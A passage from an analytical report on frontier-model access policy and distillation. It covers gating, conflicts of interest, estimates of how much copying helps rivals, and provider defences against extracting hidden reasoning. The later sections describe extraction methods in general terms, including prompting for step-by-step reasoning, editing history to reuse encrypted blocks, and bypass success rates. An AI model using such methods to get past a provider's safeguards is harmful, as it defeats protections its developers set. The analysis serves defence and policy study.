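Leicht argues that access to frontier models will become scarce and selective for three reasons that reinforce one another. Developers will restrict models to prevent misuse and distillation. Computing power is short, so serving one customer leaves less for others. The US government, once it has a formal role in releases, will use access as leverage in unrelated negotiations, as the Trump administration already does with intelligence and trade.

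Leicht expects each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to firms that pass demanding identity checks. Everyone else would get it months later, mostly through chatbots and other products with limited functions, and would get unrestricted access only when the next model was already going through the same stages. Falling prices would not help much, because they make last year's capabilities cheap when a company competing with rivals or defending itself against attackers needs this year's.

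Countries without frontier models would then have weaker businesses, public services and defences than countries with them. Leicht thinks this inequality could destabilise democracies and reopen old conflicts, though this depends on AI becoming as important as Leicht expects.

Events since have fitted Leicht's account of security better than the account of scarcity. Mythos did go to defenders first, and Lutnick's list of 26 June contained only American institutions, although Glasswing had just expanded abroad. American officials had also worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. But foreign users regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as Americans. Fable 5.2 also cost less than the version before it, whereas Leicht had expected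 frontier models to keep getting more expensive.

The best reply to the dependence objection is that removing gates would not end the dependence. If computing power is scarce, an American developer can favour American customers without any security rule, and a country with no frontier developer still has to buy from someone else. Leicht's main remedy is a bargain in which allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access. A company that broke the promise would lose the power supply to an expensive building. The guarantee would be weaker against the US government, since no contract would have let Anthropic ignore the June order. Leicht hopes that companies with billions invested abroad would lobby against such orders. That is plausible, but it gives a foreign hospital little to rely on during a sudden shutdown. Leicht therefore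 also wants these countries to keep some ability to build their own models.

### Rules that protect the companies asking for them

Many critics suspect that security is partly an excuse. Lambert calls Anthropic's campaign against Chinese distillation "the definition of regulatory capture", meaning that the company is using regulation to protect its business. Anthropic would gain a great deal from a government ban on the models of the Chinese companies it accuses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both warned policymakers about open-weight models, and David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has made a similar charge about greater scrutiny of those models.

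Glasswing creates a conflict of interest for Anthropic, which sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. A start-up with a competing product must ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to refuse. Nothing in its announcements suggests that it has refused anyone for this reason, but a rejected start-up could not easily find out whether that was why.

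Some of what Anthropic asks for would cost it money. In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing of frontier models and for the government to block or reverse the release of those that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the government stopped Anthropic's own models. The company also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months and let the state impose penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. This doesn't disprove the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors, since a large company can afford tests that might ruin a small one, but a company with only that aim would have easier ways to achieve it.

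A rule can work even if its proposer profits from it. A locksmith who campaigns for a law requiring locks on pharmacies stands to make money, but the locks may still prevent thefts. A rule should be judged by how much harm it prevents, and by whether another rule would prevent as much while doing less for the company that proposed it. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would remove several of Anthropic's competitors but would hardly stop an attacker from downloading the models elsewhere. Checks for false accounts would also protect Anthropic's revenue, but they would leave competing models on the market. Anthropic could want both rules for the same reason, but only the second would still look sensible if someone with nothing to gain had proposed it.

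Motives do affect how much to trust the evidence. Only the providers can see the accounts behind a distillation campaign, and Lambert complains that Anthropic has published few technical details. A regulator should therefore have someone independent check the records before acting on them. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in code may still be unable to tell who is behind an account, so Lambert is too quick to argue that Anthropic could secure its own API if its models were as powerful as it says. Stout argues more convincingly that if the government restricted open models while tolerating weak security at the companies that host closed ones, it would protect those companies from the results of their carelessness and give them less reason to improve.

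### Objections that fairer procedures could answer

vrypan would object to limits on the use of paid replies however fairly a provider enforced them. Lambert's doubts about gates would also survive a perfect appeals process, since a fair gate is no more use than an unfair one if the same capability is free to download. Coleman's complaint is different, because it concerns how the government chose. So is the complaint of a start-up that Anthropic turns down without explanation. Both could accept some restrictions if they knew the criteria and had somewhere to appeal.

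Published criteria would help first. Anthropic at least explained what Glasswing partners had in common, which is more than the Commerce Department did for the institutions in Lutnick's annex. Mayer Brown suggests that the government could define the technical features that worry it and publish them as a category on its export control list, so that every developer would know when the rules applied. Anthropic has proposed scoring any method of getting round a model's safeguards on four points:

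- how much the method adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others can discover it.

Amazon's method would score low on the first point if weaker models really could produce the same exploit. But Anthropic drew up the test with business partners after losing access to its own market, so a public body should set the final version and do the scoring.

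An independent reviewer could then check whether the gatekeeper had followed its criteria. The reviewer should work for neither the developer nor the agency that imposed the restriction, and should have clearance to see secret evidence. The government could still act at once in an emergency, but the restriction would lapse after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the reviewer upheld it. In June Anthropic had to get its models back through daily talks with the officials who had stopped them. When Lutnick relented, he cited Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases, but a smaller company might have had less to offer.

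A company that refuses an organisation access to a restricted model should give its reasons and let the organisation appeal to someone outside the company, particularly when the two compete. Customers whom a provider suspends by mistake could use the same process. When a case involves dangerous capabilities, the reviewer might have to keep some details confidential, because knowing exactly what triggers a refusal would help people evade it.

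OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for limits on how the government controls access to models. OpenAI said that government selection of users should not become the long-term default and asked for a "repeatable process" for releases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute and with decisions "grounded in technical facts". In these statements, neither company offered outside review of its own decisions about customers.

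Foreign customers would benefit least, because a published rule can still exclude them by nationality, and an American reviewer would have to apply it. Governments that host American data centres could ask for the same criteria to apply to their own companies, and for notice before any non-emergency withdrawal of access. Even a month's notice would give a hospital time to test another model and move its records.

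## How much copying from hosted models helps rival developers

The case for restricting access to hosted models to prevent distillation depends on how much rivals gain by copying them. In small experiments where researchers could read the teacher model's full reasoning, the gains were large. How much DeepSeek or Moonshot gained from Claude is harder to judge, because neither has published what it collected or how it used that material.

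### Experiments with visible reasoning

One of the cheapest experiments used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which at the time returned its reasoning traces through the API. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues sent the model 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and saved the traces and answers. They cut the collection to 1,000 examples, favouring hard questions from many subjects, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

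Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when software stopped it from finishing too early by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning. Gemini solved 18. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, the Qwen model's score rose from 49.0 to 59.6 per cent.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. If so, Alibaba had already done most of the work when it pre-trained the model. The choice of examples also mattered. Training on a random thousand brought the AIME score to only 11 out of 30. Training on the full 59,000 brought it to 16, one more than the chosen thousand achieved without the "Wait" trick, but took over 50 times the computing time.

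DeepSeek ran a bigger version of this experiment on its own model. It fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results for students built on Qwen2.5:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
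| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest model distilled from R1 came close to it in mathematics but lagged further behind in science, and the smallest fell far short of R1 on the AIME, a mathematics competition. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also trained small models directly with reinforcement learning, but the distilled ones did better. Copying a large model therefore works well for a developer who wants a good small one.

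Training on more examples helps, with diminishing returns. Bespoke-32B, another student of R1, was trained on 17,000 examples and scored 63.3 per cent on the AIME. DeepSeek's student of the same size was trained on 47 times as many and scored about nine points higher. Prime Intellect (2025), a company that builds open models, saw the same pattern among 7-billion-parameter models trained on 17,000, 114,000 and 800,000 examples, although the datasets differed in more than size.

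None of these students matched its teacher's AIME score, but a student can sometimes outperform a model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus on the market, which he attributes largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. A rival without access to unreleased models would find it harder to do the same.

### How much compute a distiller saves

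The compute a distiller saves is what matters for chip controls, but test scores do not measure it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, roughly estimated the saving using DeepSeek's student models. By this estimate, the models needed several times less pre-training compute than they otherwise would have on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI found such a large difference between the two tests suspicious, since it suggests that the saving depends heavily on the skill a developer wants.

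Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence about broader abilities. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect. It also considered OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, particularly those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

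Epoch AI calls this evidence "patchy" but concludes from it that distillation may let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a factor of two and a half. That would be a large gain, but the distiller would still need many chips, so Anthropic's claim that chip controls and platform controls reinforce each other would be plausible.

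Epoch AI's note on the student models DeepSeek distilled from R1 describes them as trained on R1's full token probabilities, which outside customers rarely get. But Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes plain fine-tuning on R1's text. The students' results are therefore relevant to any hosted model whose full reasoning a customer can read.

### How many tokens the accused companies collected

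In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, all obtained through false accounts. It did not say how many tokens they contained. Lambert supplied an estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

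16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion tokens

Lambert rounds the range to 150–400 billion tokens and thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The Allen Institute fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens that a developer could generate in this way, and Lambert considers ten times that amount reasonable.

For another comparison, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens, for R1's main fine-tuning stage. DeepSeek generated most of these examples with an earlier version of R1. The figures below use Lambert's assumption for every company and Anthropic's rounded total for the last row.

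| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| All three | 16 million | 160–400 billion | 25–63 |

CNAS wrote that even if the three companies divided the tokens among themselves, the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. But Anthropic reported an unequal division. MiniMax collected about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek collected fewer tokens than R1's fine-tuning data contained, even on the higher assumption.

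Epoch AI later put R1's data at about 4 billion tokens, assuming shorter examples. With that figure and Lambert's highest estimate, the three companies' combined total is about 100 times R1's data. DeepSeek's share is still slightly smaller than R1's data. If each exchange had only the 1,000 tokens that Ord assumes for an answer, the combined total would be only four times R1's data. Claude's coding replies are probably longer than that, but much of a coding exchange may be files the customer sent.

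Google disclosed a smaller campaign, which used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not name the company responsible. Using Lambert's method, CNAS estimates that this amounts to between 1 billion and 2.5 billion tokens, well under half of R1's fine-tuning data. CNAS also points out that providers have disclosed only the campaigns they detected, so the true total could be much larger.

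Volume is also a poor measure of benefit. Muennighoff and colleagues discarded over 98 per cent of their examples, keeping 1,000, and lost almost no performance. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could therefore have been useful despite the low token count. But the model Muennighoff and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5, had no special training in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek had already built R1. Some of DeepSeek's exchanges also asked Claude to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive replies. Lambert expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model.

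MiniMax clearly thought Claude was worth copying. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for Chinese companies to put so much effort into distillation if it were not worthwhile. But a modest improvement could justify the expense. Even at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic now charges for Fable 5.2, MiniMax's 130–325 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million to $13 million, while training runs in the industry cost hundreds of millions.

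### The September 2026 advisory

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI have made the strongest claim about how much distillation matters. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

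This went further than the White House had in April. Its science adviser, Kratsios, said then that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies said that distillers saw significantly shorter development times and lower costs, but they gave no estimate of either. They inferred from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was the core of the strategy. Scale and sophistication are signs of effort, and a company can put a lot of effort into something that improves its models only slightly. The agencies may have secret evidence about the benefits, but they published none.

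Their list of source models also has a problem with dates. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out later:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025
- the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in spring 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4, in May
- Grok 4, in July
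- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September

GPT-5 and the last two Claude models did not exist in mid-2025, so they do not fit the agencies' dates either. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and some of those three models could have helped train the updates. But none of them could have helped train the original R1, which the agencies described as an early 2025 release. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available early enough to have done so.

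The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Epoch AI finds the figure believable for V3's training run and estimates that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million more. Both amounts cover only chip time. The agencies are right that developing the models cost more, but staff and failed experiments would account for some of the difference even if DeepSeek had distilled nothing.

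The agencies wrote that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible but hard to square with the release dates. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Fable came out 37 days before K3. Anthropic had switched Fable off for over two weeks of that time because of the June export order, leaving Moonshot roughly 18 days to collect data, train on it and release the model.

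In an August post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert judged that Fable, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3, because fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs comes near the start of a long process. Moonshot could still have used Fable for some late adjustments, or relied on the older Claude models that the agencies list. That list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot did not need an OpenAI account to distil it.

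The dates make the list weak evidence that American models were the core of R1 or K3, but they don't rule out distillation by either company.

### Other explanations for Chinese progress

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the role of reinforcement learning in training R1. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without giving it any reasoning traces to imitate. At each step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and the training program rewarded correct answers in the right format. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its score on the AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, only 1.9 points below the final R1's score.

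R1-Zero shows that a developer can get a large gain without collecting traces from a rival, but OpenAI's models may still have helped. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-training data for V3, the model R1-Zero started from, included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, though they deny adding such text deliberately. They also think that exposure to a lot of written reasoning helped the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

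Lambert doubts the importance of distillation mainly because reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model must learn from its own attempts, which take most of the compute to generate, and Claude's attempts cannot replace them. Training on Claude's replies can give a rival's model a better start, particularly in a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The developer still has to filter data, build practice tasks and run reinforcement learning on its own chips.

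*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, likewise treats distilled data mostly as a way to start training and attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning. Lambert and the Zyphra developer have worked on models that use distilled data, so they know the process well but also have reasons to oppose restrictions on it.

The strongest model may not be the best teacher. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to improve their student models by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller teacher often works better. This weakens the argument for restricting the newest models in particular, unless Chinese companies have solved this problem.

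Toner told the Senate that other factors, including theft and the inventiveness of Chinese engineers, were "at least as important" as distillation. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, mainly creating data, but it cannot supply a complete model.

Reuters found similar disagreement when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft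 but made no firm commitments.

The documents show that distillation is common in China but do not measure its effect on the country's best models. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train an Alibaba model, but warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

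CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who similarly warns that Chinese companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". CNAS also argues that China has a less developed industry for buying expert-written training data, which would make its developers more dependent on American models. The Zyphra developer replies that China has plenty of experts who could write such data, and that companies distil because it is much cheaper. If that is right, cutting them off would raise their costs but might not hold them back for long.

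Some companies probably depend on copying more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers are the most desperate for good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies copying. The security agencies have since accused Alibaba of it, so companies with other data are evidently still tempted to copy.

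Epoch AI tried an indirect test using financial disclosures from MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A company that learns from its rivals should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's spending fitted this pattern, but Z.ai's did not. Epoch AI called the result inconclusive because it had only three companies to compare.

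### What the lag can and cannot show

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

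Epoch AI earlier measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. On the same index, which combines many tests, it found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

A short lag could mean that Chinese developers copied each American model soon after its release, or that they read the same research, hired good engineers and worked quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Several other developers also produced reasoning models within months. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, which gave them a reason to try it even without copying o1's outputs.

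The longer lag in cybersecurity could also have more than one cause. Anthropic has kept its strongest cybersecurity models away from the general public, so distillers have had fewer chances to copy them. But Chinese developers may also have put less work into that field. CNAS describes a similar difficulty in explaining why Chinese models do well on software engineering tests but less well on abstract puzzles. Software skills may be easier to distil, or Chinese companies may care more about them because customers will pay for them.

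How Chinese progress responds to changes in access could be better evidence than a single measurement of the lag. If progress slowed soon after providers suddenly made distillation much harder, that would suggest distillation is important. The Business Times has reported delays that an industry source blamed partly on stronger American safeguards. But chip controls tightened in the same period, and Raschka's figure does not show open-weight models falling further behind. Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's are based on different tests, so the difference between three months and four does not show that open-weight models are catching up either.

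### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare the same model trained with and without a hosted teacher. CNAS considers this impractical for outsiders, partly because a full training run could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It also warns that the results might quickly become outdated. A teacher that grades problems requiring 10,000 tokens of work may help much less, or much more, when the problems require 10 million.

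An American developer would not need access to Chinese models and data, because it could use its own. It could take a saved copy of a pre-trained model as the student and make three versions:

- one trained without any outside teacher;
- one trained with the best open-weight model as a teacher;
- one trained with a hosted frontier model as a teacher.

Each version would get the same budget for chips, data and access to its teacher, and would go through full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer would repeat each run several times, test the resulting models on tasks none of them had seen, and measure how much compute each version needed to reach the same score.

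Starting from a saved model would avoid repeating pre-training, which is usually a large part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that R1's pre-training cost about $5 million and everything after it about $1 million. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so a current version would cost much more than $1 million, but it need not cost as much as three complete models. This approach would not measure any benefit from adding distilled text to pre-training, which CNAS says also happens. A smaller experiment could test that separately.

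The result could also be converted into time. Suppose the version without a teacher needed four times as much compute as the version with the hosted teacher, and the rival's available compute doubled every six months. The hosted teacher would then save the rival about a year. If an open-weight teacher saved nearly as much, though, even perfect controls on hosted models would barely slow the rival, because it could download a teacher instead.

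## Whether hiding chains of thought prevents them from being copied

The student models that gained most in the distillation experiments were trained on the complete reasoning of R1 or Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now withhold their models' complete reasoning from customers, so a rival must either get around their protections or train a model on the answers. The providers made their protections harder to get around during 2026, but they can do less to prevent training on the answers because they sell those answers to customers.

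### Four protections and what they cost

Providers began by sending summaries in place of the full chain of thought. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the hidden reasoning was typically about four times as long. One summary printed in the paper, for a problem about vectors, lists the steps ("compute", "set the proportional relationship") but none of the calculations. The answer that came with it sets out the whole calculation in a few lines. On problems like this, sending a summary instead of the reasoning protects very little, because the answer shows the method.

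According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the instructions for the model that summarizes Claude's reasoning may change, so a developer debugging a prompt could see different summaries without having changed anything. The first few lines of the summaries are more detailed, to help developers improve their prompts. Customers who want the full reasoning of a Claude 4 model must ask their account team, which suggests that the provider can make exceptions for customers it knows.

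A customer who receives a summary can still ask the model for its full chain of thought, so providers train models to refuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes model training as one layer of a defence that also includes safeguards, detection and enforcement. Because refusal is learned, an unusual request may get past it. The model also has to distinguish a distiller from a pupil who asks how it solved an equation. It can write the pupil a fresh explanation without repeating its hidden text, but a distiller can train another model on that explanation too. The explanation may also differ from the reasoning the model used, so it is less useful to a developer looking for the cause of an error.

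Classifiers, separate programs that look for suspicious requests and replies, catch some of what refusal training misses. Anthropic built some to detect attempts to elicit chains of thought. DeepSeek had made such attempts by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished responses. According to Semafor, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company uses machine learning and human review to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

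Anthropic's classifiers sometimes block honest requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but adds that Anthropic can charge for a request that it wrongly blocks. That rate is low for someone who asks a few questions a day, but an agent that calls the model 300 times during one task is more exposed. If the classifiers wrongly blocked one honest request in a thousand, at random, about a quarter of such tasks would hit at least one false alarm.

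The last protection, the encrypted block, lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning in a long conversation. The provider has the customer's software hold the encrypted reasoning between messages and send it back. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this saves the provider from storing the reasoning for every conversation. The customer cannot read the reasoning because it is encrypted, and cannot replace it with invented reasoning because the block carries a code calculated from its contents, which stops matching if anyone alters them.

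To keep the reasoning on its own servers, the provider would have needed disk space. It would also have had to decide how long to keep each conversation's reasoning and protect a large store of private material from thieves. Some business customers choose a service because it keeps no record of their conversations, and they might have objected.

Encrypted blocks have their own drawbacks. The customer holds a copy that the provider cannot take back, so if the protection fails, blocks saved months earlier may be exposed along with new ones. The customer also cannot see what is in a block. A developer who posts a conversation online to get help with a bug might remove every password from the visible text and still publish one inside the encrypted reasoning. Encryption hides the reasoning from people but not from the model, which has to read it to continue from it, so the provider still depends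 on the model not to repeat it.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The providers then blocked the method. On 30 September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

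Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers commonly alter the earlier part of a conversation. One of the company's new defences is therefore to check that each encrypted block comes back to the API with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error.

A second rule limits who can use a block. On some models, Claude can read a block only if it comes from the account that created it or from a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. This makes it harder for a distiller to move saved conversations to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. It also protects developers who share conversations without realising what the blocks contain. Anthropic has not applied the two rules to the same models:

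| Models | Who is subject to the check for edits | Is reasoning limited to the account that created it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

The check applies to Anthropic's direct customers and to those who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. That spared established customers a sudden change, but distillers with older accounts could still edit conversations on four of the six models.

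Honest developers also edit conversations. Suppose a company's coding assistant has exchanged 40 messages with Claude. Long conversations are expensive because the model processes the whole history each time, so the company's software replaces the first 30 messages with a short summary. The blocks in the last ten messages were produced with the original 30 in place, so they no longer match the edited conversation, and the next request fails.

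The company can tell the API to drop the blocks that don't match. The request then goes through, but Claude cannot see its earlier reasoning and may have to repeat it. Anthropic says this can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for, and recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary fix. Software that inserts reminders into a conversation or changes the available tools partway through can run into the same error.

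Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits to a conversation's history. One summarises older messages while keeping recent ones word for word, and another lets developers add or remove tools during a conversation. Both were still in beta when Anthropic described them. Leaving the history unchanged also makes replies cheaper and faster, because the API can reuse more of the work it has already done on a prompt.

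Companies that sell competing coding tools built on Claude may have to rewrite the code their products use to manage long conversations, while users of Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, don't have to change anything. These companies may also come to rely on Anthropic's summarising tool instead of their own, which would make it harder to switch to another provider's model. Anthropic's security reason for the change is credible, and almost any rule about edits would affect these companies, but the change gives Claude Code an advantage.

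OpenAI adopted a similar rule. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), the company's API automatically drops reasoning that follows an edited message, so the developer's request does not fail. OpenAI's classifiers also check for hidden reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. O’Shei, a developer, objects that users need the reasoning to supervise agents, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, users may take longer to stop the agent, which might by then have deleted something important.

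Neither company's rule stops a distiller from saving ordinary answers, because a distiller can ask thousands of separate questions and keep the replies without ever editing a conversation or sending back a block.

### How far extraction has fallen

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), early evidence suggests that the company's new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes a narrower version of Anthropic's claim, in which "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That is also a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent, but in reasoning tokens rather than in harvested data generally.

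Reasoning tokens are only part of what distillers want. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot and MiniMax had targeted Claude's coding and tool use. A distiller can learn much of that from finished code and Claude's actions, which aren't reasoning tokens. If a company stopped trying to extract reasoning and collected twice as many answers instead, Anthropic's measure would still fall sharply.

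For a sense of scale, the reduction can be applied to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February:

16 million × 10% = 1.6 million

16 million × 1% = 160,000

At the first figure, distillers would keep 1.6 million exchanges, twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its student models on R1. At the second, they would keep 160,000, slightly more than the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The larger amount would be a major source of training data, but the smaller, divided among three companies, might help only with a few narrow skills. The calculation is only illustrative, because February's figure counted exchanges of all kinds and October's counted reasoning tokens.

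Both figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it detects. If the new defences drove some distillers to methods that Anthropic hasn't noticed, the measured fall would be larger than the real one. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. If extraction was unusually heavy in the month used for comparison, a 90 per cent reduction might only bring the volume back to normal.

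However, the October figure may understate the effect of the current rules. In October, the check for edits covered only new accounts. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November and applied the check to every account that uses them.

OpenAI tested how often attempts to extract its models' protected reasoning succeeded. O'Shei reports a success rate of 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These are averages from internal tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

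The earlier figure is more surprising, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the August disclosure, and more than half of the attacks in its tests still worked on that model. Closing one route had evidently left others open. The new figure is a great improvement, but it covers only attacks that OpenAI knew how to test, and attackers look for ones it doesn't know about.

Even a success rate of 0.2 per cent would produce 2,000 traces from a million attempts, twice the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their model. But a million attempts would be hard to hide from OpenAI's classifiers, and Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a much larger collection. The new success rate would probably make extraction impractical for a distiller that needs hundreds of thousands of traces.

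### Students trained on reconstructed reasoning

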